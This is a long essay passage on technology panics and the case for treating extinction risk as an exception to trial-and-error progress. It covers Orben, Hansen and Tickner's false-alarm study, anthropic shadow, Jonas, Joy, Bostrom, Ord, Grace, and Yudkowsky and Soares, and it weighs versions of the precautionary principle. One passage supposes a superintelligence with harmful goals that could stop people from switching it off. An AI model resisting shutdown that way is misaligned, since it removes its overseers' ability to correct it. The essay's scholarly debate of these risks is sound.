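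Better evidence comes from radio. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) describes a 1941 paper by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children aged six to sixteen. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. The children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. The dramas may have harmed them, or anxious and sickly children may have spent more time by the radio.

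Americans owned about 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. A director of the Child Study Association complained of radio in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out", though she noticed that parents had reacted much the same way to the cinema, the telephone, the car and the cheap paperback. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones to listen to a radio play.

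Contrary evidence can have little effect during a panic, as it did with television. An American task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violence in society, even though important earlier studies had found that watching such violence did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal Pediatrics urged doctors not to minimise television's effects "simply because the literature does not contain straightforward, statistically validated research".

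Orben argues that the same cycle begins again with each new technology. The technology spreads quickly, often among children, just as some worrying social change is under way, and people connect the two. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for an answer. The scientists treat the technology as wholly new, so they start almost from nothing and work too slowly to guide policy. Before they finish, attention moves to another technology. She compares the researchers to Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder up the same hill for ever.

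ITIF's podcast episode *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces Orben's work with a remark about "generations of fear mongers". Her paper supports the idea that people worry about new media whether or not they have good evidence, but she doesn't conclude that new technologies are harmless. She complains that slow research delays the policies needed to make sure that technologies benefit society. She also says that a panic usually ends because people have moved on to the next one. So the fact that the fear of radio faded doesn't show that it was wrong.

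Her explanation also fits some alarms better than others. Panics about media are typically about children or another group with little power, and the critics seldom think they are in danger themselves. People who warn of extinction do include themselves among the victims, though this doesn't make them right.

### How many alarms were really false

A list of silly alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because whoever compiled it left out the sensible ones. A list of warnings that proved right has the same defect. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dealt entirely with hazards that people had been warned about and failed to act on in time. The second (2013) has a chapter on lead in petrol. Such cases prove that early warnings can be right, but the editors chose them because the warnings were right.

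A chapter in the second volume comes closer to a fair test. While preparing the first volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. So Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 claimed false alarms, most of them from a handful of works critical of regulation.

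They accepted a case only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk wasn't real. Their table sorts the 88 cases as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 |
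| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Avoiding one risk would create another | 6 |
| A false alarm that led to regulation | 4 |

The 28 real risks include damage to the ozone layer, lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and global warming. Seven of the 88 cases in the table come from a work Wildavsky published in 1995. Hansen and Tickner class five of the seven as real risks and none as a false alarm. One of the five is acid rain, and Wildavsky was partly right about it. An American government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east.

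The four confirmed false alarms weren't all attempts to stop a technology. In 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among vaccinated people.

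Here precaution meant using a technology on an enormous scale. It also meant doing more in another of the four cases, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In the other two cases, regulators wrongly held back a product. They required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which caused cancer in rats by a process that appears not to matter in humans, and they were slow to allow food producers to kill germs with radiation.

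Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. They counted only four in 88 cases, which is striking because critics of regulation had supplied most of the cases. But the result depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined, since it is very difficult to prove that something is harmless. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic, so hardly any cancer scare could count as definitely false. Many of the 32 undecided cases may be false alarms that nobody has yet been able to confirm.

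The definition also leaves out alarms that governments ignored, which matter in judging how often warnings are right. One of the 11 is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. It began with a study of twelve children. Ten of the researchers behind it later withdrew their support for its findings, and a series of much larger studies found no connection. Health agencies rightly went on recommending the vaccine, but many parents refused it, which shows that a false alarm can be dangerous even if no government acts on it.

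Even if all 11 of these alarms were baseless, the 43 cases would include 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. The real risks would outnumber the false alarms by nearly two to one, although critics had picked out these warnings as mistaken. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they would have to reclassify a good many to reverse that result.

Even after any reclassification, a historical count will tend to include too few unnecessary bans, because they are harder to discover than missed dangers. When a government bans a harmless product, nobody uses it, so nobody learns from experience that it was harmless. A dangerous product that is permitted eventually harms people, and that harm provides the evidence. The likely undercount of unnecessary bans supports Wildavsky's position.

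### The alarms that nobody could record

Every recorded warning of human extinction is either false or not yet fulfilled, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. The historical record therefore can't include a case in which people ignored such a warning and went extinct.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure how far this can mislead people. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, whose likelihood scientists often estimate from traces of past events. Their simplest model has a catastrophe with a probability *P* of happening in some period of the past, and a probability *Q* that humanity survives if it does. Given that people are here to ask the question, the probability that it happened is

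*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

The paper gives an example in which the chance of a catastrophe, *P*, is 0.5 and the chance that people survive it, *Q*, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, the catastrophe would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets it missed, that makes 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, about 9%, have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the chance of such a disaster would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, because the true chance was 50%.

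The error grows as the disaster becomes more deadly. If nobody ever survives such a disaster, no inhabited planet has any trace of one, whether the true chance was one in a million or nine in ten. The part of history that nobody could observe is called the anthropic shadow ("anthropic" refers here to the conditions observers need to exist). "Anthropic Shadow" argues that the bias affects a risk if the disaster could have wiped out humans or their ancestors, if its probability is uncertain enough, and if the estimate depends largely on records from the Earth.

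Their argument applies to at least one worry about technology, the fear that a particle accelerator might destabilise empty space and destroy everything. Rees and the physicist Piet Hut answered that cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without any such disaster. Ćirković and colleagues call this reassurance partially misleading, because nobody would be here to notice if the disaster had happened. They don't conclude that accelerators are dangerous. Scientists can often find evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, for example by counting the asteroids near the Earth instead of the old craters on it.

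The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the central claim. He agrees that people could never find in their own past a catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth, but he denies that this biases their estimates of the risk in the way that studying only survivors biases other research.

An example shows why someone might agree with him. Suppose 1,200 people each fire a six-chamber revolver once at their own heads. Half of the revolvers are empty, and the other half have five bullets. All 600 people with empty revolvers survive, along with about 100 of the others. If every survivor guesses that his revolver was empty, 600 of the roughly 700 will be right. A survivor could never have observed his own death, but his survival is still good evidence that he was safe.

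The arithmetic is correct in both the planets and the revolver examples. On the planets, the danger is fixed at 50%, and survivors go wrong if they simply count the disasters in their past. The people with revolvers don't know how great the danger was, and they are right to think it was probably small, because safe situations leave more survivors. A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that the man with the revolver was there before he fired, while nobody was around before the disasters of the distant past. But the revolver is the closer comparison for recent technology, because people were alive before the first atomic bomb test and could have predicted what would happen.

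But even if Thomas is right, we can learn very little about small risks from survival. If the loaded revolvers had a hundred chambers and one bullet each, almost everyone would survive, and a survivor could be only very slightly more confident that his revolver was empty. If twenty past technologies had each carried an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about an 82% chance of surviving them all. At 10% each, the chance would have been only about 12%. Humanity's survival is therefore fairly good evidence that inventions don't often carry a 10% risk of extinction, but almost no evidence that they don't often carry a 1% risk.

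### Applying the record to a new warning

The history of alarms justifies some scepticism. Preston was a doctor who had studied hundreds of children, and the fear about the vaccine began in a respected medical journal, so sincerity and credentials don't prove that an alarm is sound. Someone who offers only a strong feeling that an invention will end badly deserves little attention, even if they fear extinction.

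People's mistaken fears about bicycles don't show that a warning backed by specific evidence is probably false. Earlier warnings that a particular invention could kill everyone are a better comparison, but there have been few, and one of the most serious concerned nuclear weapons, which still exist.

Even if 99 out of 100 warnings about new technology are false, people who know nothing else about the next one should give it a 1% chance of being true. If the warning is that bicycles will stretch people's faces, they can ignore it and see what happens. A 1% chance of extinction is much harder to ignore, and waiting to see, which exposed most of the false alarms, isn't an option.

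Wildavsky advised people to "sample the unknown in small doses". This is possible for most inventions, which is the best argument for letting them go ahead. Doctors can give a new drug to a few volunteers, and a town can try a water purifier. But nobody can release a highly contagious virus to just a few people and then decide whether to continue.

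## The case for treating extinction as an exception

Wildavsky defends new technology on the grounds that people usually become safer through trial and error. Someone can agree with him and still treat extinction as an exception, because people have to survive an error to learn from it. The argument for this exception has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Technical progress is usually good for people, largely because they can notice its mistakes and correct them.
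2. Nobody can correct extinction.
3. Some technologies carry a real chance of causing it.
4. Waiting can show how great the danger is, or reduce it.
5. So the reasoning that favours going ahead with most technologies favours slowing these ones.

Someone who wants the best average result may have reason to try an invention at once if it can be withdrawn, but to study it first if it can't, without any change in their attitude to technology. Suppose an invention has a nine in ten chance of doing one unit of good a year for a century, and a one in ten chance of doing ten units of harm a year instead. People can try it at once, or spend ten years finding out which kind it is. If they can withdraw a harmful invention after a year, trying it at once is worth 89 units on average (90 of expected good minus one of expected harm), while studying it first is worth only 81, because they lose ten years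 of benefit. If they can't withdraw it, the expected harm rises to 100, so trying it at once is worth −10, while studying it first is still worth 81.

The case for delay depends heavily on whether waiting helps. If ten years of study revealed nothing, people would still have to go ahead at an expected loss or give up the invention. Grace gives several reasons to think that time would help with AI. Safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the covid pandemic. She adds that a year's delay gives eight billion people a year each, so only a tiny part of that time has to be useful. These are reasonable hopes, but they don't show how much a year's delay would reduce the risk.

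The first atomic bomb is a more definite example. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the programmer Bill Joy traces the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere to a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller. A revised calculation reduced the estimated chance to three in a million, and Teller says he was later able to rule it out entirely. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a chance of three in a million means roughly 7,000 expected deaths, which a government at war might accept. The physicists calculated the risk while the project continued, so the example supports studying a danger before taking the dangerous step, but not necessarily stopping all the work that leads up to it.

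The argument is aimed at people who value technology for its results. Someone who thinks inventors have a right to invent regardless of the results could reject the first premise, though few people think that right includes risking everyone else's life. The argument also doesn't address what would be lost by waiting, so it gives a legitimate reason to slow a dangerous technology, but not necessarily a sufficient one.

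### Jonas and the forbidden stake

Hans Jonas was a German-born philosopher who left Germany when the Nazis came to power and later fought them in the British army. He published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979.

In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas argues that technology has made earlier ethics inadequate, because moral philosophers had always assumed that the human condition was fixed and that people's actions had a short reach, and neither was true any longer. People's power to change the world was growing while their ability to predict the results was shrinking, according to *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books. This is close to Lyons's complaint that know-how outruns wisdom, but Jonas draws a narrower rule from it. People should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine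 human life", in the translation quoted by *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004). He also states the rule as a prohibition on ever gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

A rule against ever gambling with the whole of humanity is attractive, because a man may bet his own savings on a business but not his neighbour's, and humanity belongs to nobody. But the rule can't help anyone choose between two such gambles. If a large asteroid were heading for the Earth, Bostrom mentions, people might deflect it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. Nuclear weapons are themselves one of the technologies that might wipe people out, so humanity is at risk whether people keep the bombs or get rid of them. To choose, they would have to compare the probabilities.

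The word "essence" causes a different problem because it widens the rule from killing everyone to changing what people are like. That could include genetic engineering that left everybody alive and content. There may be good arguments against such engineering, but people disagree much more about what is essential to humanity than about whether it would be bad for everyone to die.

Jonas also wanted decision-makers to give bad forecasts priority over good ones, as Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear*. This makes sense when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. As a general rule it goes too far, since a far-fetched bad forecast would then override a well-supported good one. Jonas called imagining a disaster to learn what we value the "heuristics of fear." People often know what they don't want before they know what they want, and they may not notice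 that they care about something until they picture losing it. Imagining a disaster doesn't show how likely it is, however, and a vivid picture may make it seem more likely than it is.

Hans Jonas argued that it's unjust to deride alarmists when things don't turn out so badly, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". This is a fair defence of a prophet whom people heeded. But if everyone ignored the warning and nothing happened, the warning didn't prevent anything, and the prophet needs some other defence.

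### Joy and the Unabomber's page

Joy is a less likely critic of technology than Jonas. He wrote much of an early and influential version of the Unix operating system, and he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when he published his essay in the magazine Wired. He says his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, where he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that troubled Joy most was a prediction that people would let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide.

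Readers of Kurzweil's book had to turn the page to discover that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written this. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people during a 17-year campaign against modern technology and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and Kaczynski himself "clearly a Luddite", but says that these descriptions aren't enough to dismiss the argument, and he saw some merit in the passage. He began showing it to friends and watching their reactions when they found out who wrote it.

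Joy was right that a murderer can make a sound argument, but quoting Kaczynski did his essay little good. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on the quotation. Kaczynski's passage is about people growing dependent on machines, while Joy was mostly worried about things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. He had in mind engineered germs, intelligent robots, and microscopic machines that might multiply until they had consumed every living thing. Lyons's bees and mongooses did so much damage because they also multiplied, and nobody can withdraw a product that breeds.

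The danger also differed from that of nuclear weapons because it wouldn't require rare materials or large factories. Joy thought knowledge alone might let a small group, or one person, cause destruction on a scale that had previously required a state. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The United States had recognised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them.

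Joy denies being a Luddite, and his essay supports the denial. He says the Industrial Revolution immeasurably improved everyone's life. He also thinks golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care. His chief fear about genetic engineering is an artificial plague. He says his grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, welcomed the many medical advances she saw but strongly opposed the overuse of antibiotics.

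Joy's forecasts were less reliable than his distinctions. In 2000, he thought it quite likely that "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, would be developed within 20 years. More than 25 years later, nobody has built one. It wasn't foolish to worry, but a ban on nanotechnology research would have blocked many harmless uses to prevent a danger that still hasn't arrived. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

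### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

Bostrom gave the argument its most systematic form two years after Joy's essay. He writes that the usual approach, to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", is unworkable when the damage is extinction. He also thinks people may fear extinction less than they should, because nobody has ever seen it happen to humans. Their instincts and institutions developed in response to dangers that some people always survived, such as wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and wars.

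He also argues that markets will provide too little protection, because safety from extinction benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it. If a country with a twentieth of the world's population pays for a precaution alone, its citizens get only about a twentieth of the benefit to people now alive, so it might refuse even when the precaution is well worth its cost for the world as a whole. Wildavsky's experimenters suffer from many of their own mistakes, but a company that risks everyone's life keeps the profits and bears only a tiny share of the risk.

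Bostrom's best evidence that the danger isn't purely imaginary is a laboratory accident. Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive for controlling mice, and the modified virus killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus is harmless to people, but the researchers had made it deadlier without meaning to, and they published their method. The accident is a long way from showing that anyone could make a virus that killed every human being.

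Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares natural and human dangers. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, so Ord infers that they are unlikely to destroy it in the next century and puts their combined risk at around one in 10,000. Nearly all of his one-in-six estimate of the total risk comes from human activity, including one in ten from AI that doesn't share human values and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Like Lyons, he thinks people's power has outgrown their wisdom. He concludes that they need to become wiser, but he rejects giving up technology because a future without further progress would lose most of what makes survival worth hoping for.

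It is odd to call such a view Luddism. Grace's comparison with radioactive toothpaste was meant to answer that charge. She also asks whether the original Luddites were wrong to want to avoid the new machines if they thought the machines would make life worse. The answer depends on whose life they meant.

Grace suspects that some people who take the danger from AI seriously resist slowing it because they can't bear to be "superficially on the side of Luddism", or because they hope that AI will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. She doubts that they have to choose between slowing AI and living longer, because narrower systems built for medical research might do a good deal for longevity without anyone trying to create a machine that pursues its own goals. She admits that others disagree, and if they are right, people would die because AI was slowed.

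Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods and understanding to build superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Neither opposes technology in general. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and later decided that it would be extremely dangerous.

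Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, so their case doesn't depend on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. If they are right, almost any moral view condemns going ahead, and the benefits of superintelligence hardly matter because nobody would live to enjoy them. But they have to defend a far more confident prediction than Ord does. A reader who thinks they have overstated the danger tenfold would put the risk at about one in ten, which is Ord's figure, and could still accept the exception.

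### Delaying the dangerous and hastening the protective

Bostrom doubts that anyone can permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential. But people might be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, so he recommends "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, a weapon does less harm if a vaccine already exists, so he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective clothing and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

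This policy is even harder to describe as opposition to progress, because half of it is speeding up protective technologies. Somebody also has to decide which technologies those are. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, although he had already named badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction. He reasoned that people would have to face that danger eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with all the others.

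Whether this reasoning works depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. Suppose its arrival carries a 20% risk of extinction, and other dangers carry a 1% risk every decade until it arrives. If people build it now, they have an 80% chance of surviving. If they wait 20 years, they have about a 98% chance of surviving the other dangers until then. Waiting is then safer only if it reduces the risk from superintelligence to below about 18.4%. People should clearly wait if they can use the 20 years to halve the risk, but they should hurry if it will be 20% whenever they build superintelligence. Bostrom's argument treated the risk as the same whenever superintelligence arrives, and someone who thinks that research can lower it would move superintelligence to the other list. Grace notes a similar argument for speed from 2015 and says she hasn't heard it recently.

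Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though also for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up whatever makes it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He also worries about giving too much power to whoever is in charge of safety, whereas Bostrom included surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing. Buterin still allows for a pause. In his 2025 update, he suggested that if milder measures such as legal liability weren't enough, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

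The main objection to these schemes is that safe research is hard to separate from dangerous research. The mousepox team was working on pest control. A scientist who wants a vaccine may need to learn what makes a virus spread, which a terrorist would also want to know. Joy points out that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics don't divide clearly into commercial and military uses, whereas nuclear technology did to some extent. He also distrusted a defence proposed by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, a sort of immune system for the planet made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy replied that it might attack living things instead, as a person's immune system sometimes attacks the body.

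The objection is strong for work on the viruses themselves, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Air filters, stocks of masks and tests for infection don't help anyone make a plague. At the other extreme, the main result of some experiments would be a more dangerous germ. A lot of research falls in between and helps both attackers and defenders, and here the advice to hasten protection and delay danger is little help. If a restriction slows protection and danger equally, they still arrive in the same order, and people gain only whatever else they can do with the time.

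### Whether the exception would swallow the rule

Anyone can invent a story in which a technology kills everyone. For example, mobile phones might slowly make people infertile, or a new fertiliser might eventually destroy all crops. If such a story were enough to qualify a technology for the exception, every invention would qualify, and people who claimed to favour progress would never support any specific technology.

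Advocates of the exception haven't used it so freely. Bostrom leaves air pollution, a gradual loss of fertility, and religious prophecies of doom off his list of sudden extinctions because he considers them too unlikely to cause extinction. He also ranks an accident with self-copying machines below their deliberate misuse, since careful engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature. But his list includes a category called "something unforeseen". Remembering that such dangers may exist is sensible, but the category can't help anyone decide which technologies to slow, because it applies to all of them. It also applies to slowing them, since people might need a delayed invention to survive an unforeseen danger.

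To keep the exception narrow, its defenders should have to explain how the harm would reach everyone and why people couldn't stop it once it had begun. Trains don't meet this test, because a crash kills the passengers and leaves everyone else free to change the brakes. Asbestos killed a great many people, but it couldn't spread by itself, and governments could ban it. An engineered virus might meet the test if it were contagious and deadly enough. A superintelligence might too, if it had harmful goals and could prevent people from switching it off. Most technologies have no plausible explanation of this kind, though how strong the evidence for one must be is a separate question.

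The exception could still extend from a dangerous technology to whatever helps people build it. Joy worried that his own work on software and microprocessors might provide the tools to build a machine that replaced humanity. If that danger is a reason to slow superintelligence, it might also be a reason to slow the development of faster chips, then the factories that make them, then the power stations that run the factories. But each step would deprive people of more harmless uses and target the danger less precisely. A limit on power stations would leave hospitals short of electricity and might barely affect an AI company that could outbid them for it. The case for the exception therefore weakens as it extends further, although the exception could easily cover the most advanced chips before becoming unreasonable.

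### Whether the stakes silence everything else

Critics also fear that once people consider extinction, they will ignore every other reason. The arithmetic can have that effect. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives if only people now alive count, but a hundred million if a hundred trillion future people count as well. Concerns about jobs, privacy or a delayed medicine seem tiny beside that number, even if the one in a million was a guess.

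In his own paper, Bostrom gives a frightening example in which a laboratory has invented an assembler, dangerous self-copying machines will be much easier to build than any defence against them, and one country refuses to accept regulation. If persuasion failed, he writes, other countries would have to use force or threaten it. The need to prevent humanity's destruction would override the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty, so they could act before that country had attacked anyone. He adds that the force should be no greater than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility.

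It's hard to disagree with Bostrom given everything he stipulates, but real leaders would be acting on a forecast, like Joy's about assemblers. If it was wrong, they would have started a war for nothing, and if the other country had nuclear weapons, they might have caused the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. Jonas faced a related accusation, that his appeal to fear invited authoritarian government in the name of the environment. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) defends him against it. Whatever Jonas intended, a government that wants emergency powers has an obvious motive to claim that a catastrophe is coming.

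The extinction argument doesn't require anyone to ignore these dangers. None of its premises is about future generations, and the deaths of eight billion people are enough to make it serious. Ord cares a great deal about the future, but he also appeals to what we owe people alive today and those who built the world we inherited. If future people do count, they can also count against a ban, because someone could multiply the chance that it would leave humanity permanently stagnant by the same hundred trillion lives. Large numbers therefore don't automatically favour caution, and they can support almost any conclusion when the probabilities are guesses.

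Bostrom suggests that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, but he calls this a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. It differs from the rule of always choosing the action with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever we do, so under that rule, he jokes, we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

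Critics also argue that the whole category makes lesser disasters look unimportant. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold unnecessarily high and demotes events that would cause suffering across the planet but leave survivors. A commentary from IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies, argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. It also complains that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and neglects the opportunities that come with it.

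Bostrom says that calling a disaster survivable doesn't make it acceptable. Disasters short of extinction can also justify stopping a technology, though a reader could easily miss this. A virus that killed half of humanity would kill four billion people, who would gain nothing from the survivors' ability to learn from the error. Extinction is special because it removes every chance of correction, but other disasters can remove much of that chance and deserve caution in proportion. The ordinary losses that caution causes matter too. If a pause delays a medicine, the patients who needed it have a real complaint even if the pause was right, and the people it protected owe them some help.

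## How strong the evidence of danger must be

Someone who accepts extinction as an exception still has to decide which warnings of extinction deserve action. Many people turn to the precautionary principle, but it comes in so many versions that its supporters and critics often argue about different rules.

### Weak and strong precaution

The governments that signed the Rio Declaration in 1992 agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This weak version of the precautionary principle forbids people to demand certainty, but lets them decide that a precaution costs too much. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) calls such versions truisms, though useful ones. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody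 should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is really a problem.

In 1994, a European conference on the seas adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle, declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it. In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2009) explains that the weak version is advice on how to weigh costs against benefits properly, while the strong version requires people to ignore the activity's benefits and the dangers of whatever they do instead.

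The strong version of the precautionary principle seems well suited to extinction risks, since no outcome is worse and there is nearly always a little doubt about safety. But Sunstein objects that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. As Wildavsky had argued, keeping a new product off the market can also lead to deaths. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident will probably burn more coal, which has its own dangers.

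Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Europeans, for example, have been more cautious than Americans about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. People mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whatever comes easily to mind. These habits explain many ordinary scares, but the last could also make people fear extinction too little, as Bostrom suspected.

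In a 2002 objection about bare possibilities, Neil Manson compares the strong principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God if there is any chance he exists, because the reward would be so great. The standard reply is that a different god might exist who punishes that belief. In Manson's example, as Clarke retells it, the United States cuts its carbon emissions to prevent a climate disaster, but the cuts might cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. Similarly, a halt to AI research could kill everyone if a future plague came that only an advanced AI could have stopped. Nobody can rule that out either, so a bare possibility of catastrophe counts against both halting and continuing.

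In *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle* (2005), Clarke applied these objections to calls for a halt to research on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that any version of the principle strong enough to support major restrictions gives contradictory advice, and that weaker versions avoid the contradiction but can't support such restrictions. He is right that a weak version can't justify a moratorium alone. But it doesn't rule one out, and it could justify one when combined with good evidence that a technology is dangerous.

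John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to defend the strong version by distinguishing the duty not to harm from the duty to help. Most people think it is worse to drown a child than to fail to save one. Likewise, releasing a technology that kills everyone would be worse than failing to provide its benefits, regardless of how many people each affects. Clarke replies that the two duties can be of the same kind, and that a duty not to harm can sometimes be outweighed. For example, it may be right to knock out a well-meaning bystander who is about to set off a bomb by accident. The distinction favours caution about extinction, but a government that bans a medicine also interferes with the patients who wanted it, rather than merely failing to help them.

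### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule in 2006. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two options. The first gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, it seems sensible to take the second and give up the chance of an extra $50.

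This is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It avoids the contradiction in the strong principle because it compares the options with each other. But it gives absurd advice in ordinary life, where it would stop people from ever flying to a better job. Gardiner therefore follows the philosopher John Rawls in limiting it to cases that meet certain conditions, and adds the last one himself:

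- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

People could hardly accept extinction, but the maximin rule favours caution only if the cautious option has a better worst case. If people could also go extinct while they waited, for example from a plague that the delayed technology would have prevented, both options have the same worst case and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

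The lack of reliable probabilities fits superintelligence well. It fits asteroids badly, because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits.

The condition about gains is the most difficult to apply. A particle collider probably meets it, since most people could wait for a discovery about quarks. But Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and those gains matter a great deal to someone with an incurable disease. A short delay sacrifices much less than a ban, so the condition might hold for a pause of a few months but fail for one of fifty years. Clarke concludes that Gardiner's rule works but covers far fewer cases than supporters of precaution want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is more critical, and its abstract states that precautionary practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong.

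Requiring outcomes to be realistic brings back the original problem. Clarke notes that Gardiner admits he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. Sunstein adds that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already given it a low probability, though the rule is meant for people who have no probabilities. With extinction, the dispute is usually about whether the outcome is realistic.

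Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, would relax the condition about gains. Even without probabilities, he says, people can often judge how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and how much they would give up to avoid it. If one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15, the second looks better unless the drop from −5 to −6 means death. He warns that a society that tried to eliminate every uncertain catastrophe might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely. Still, he concludes that it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. Nassim Taleb goes further, arguing that no benefit can justify risking total ruin.

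No general rule has settled which dangers are genuine. In two cases, physicists had to settle it for a particular machine.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

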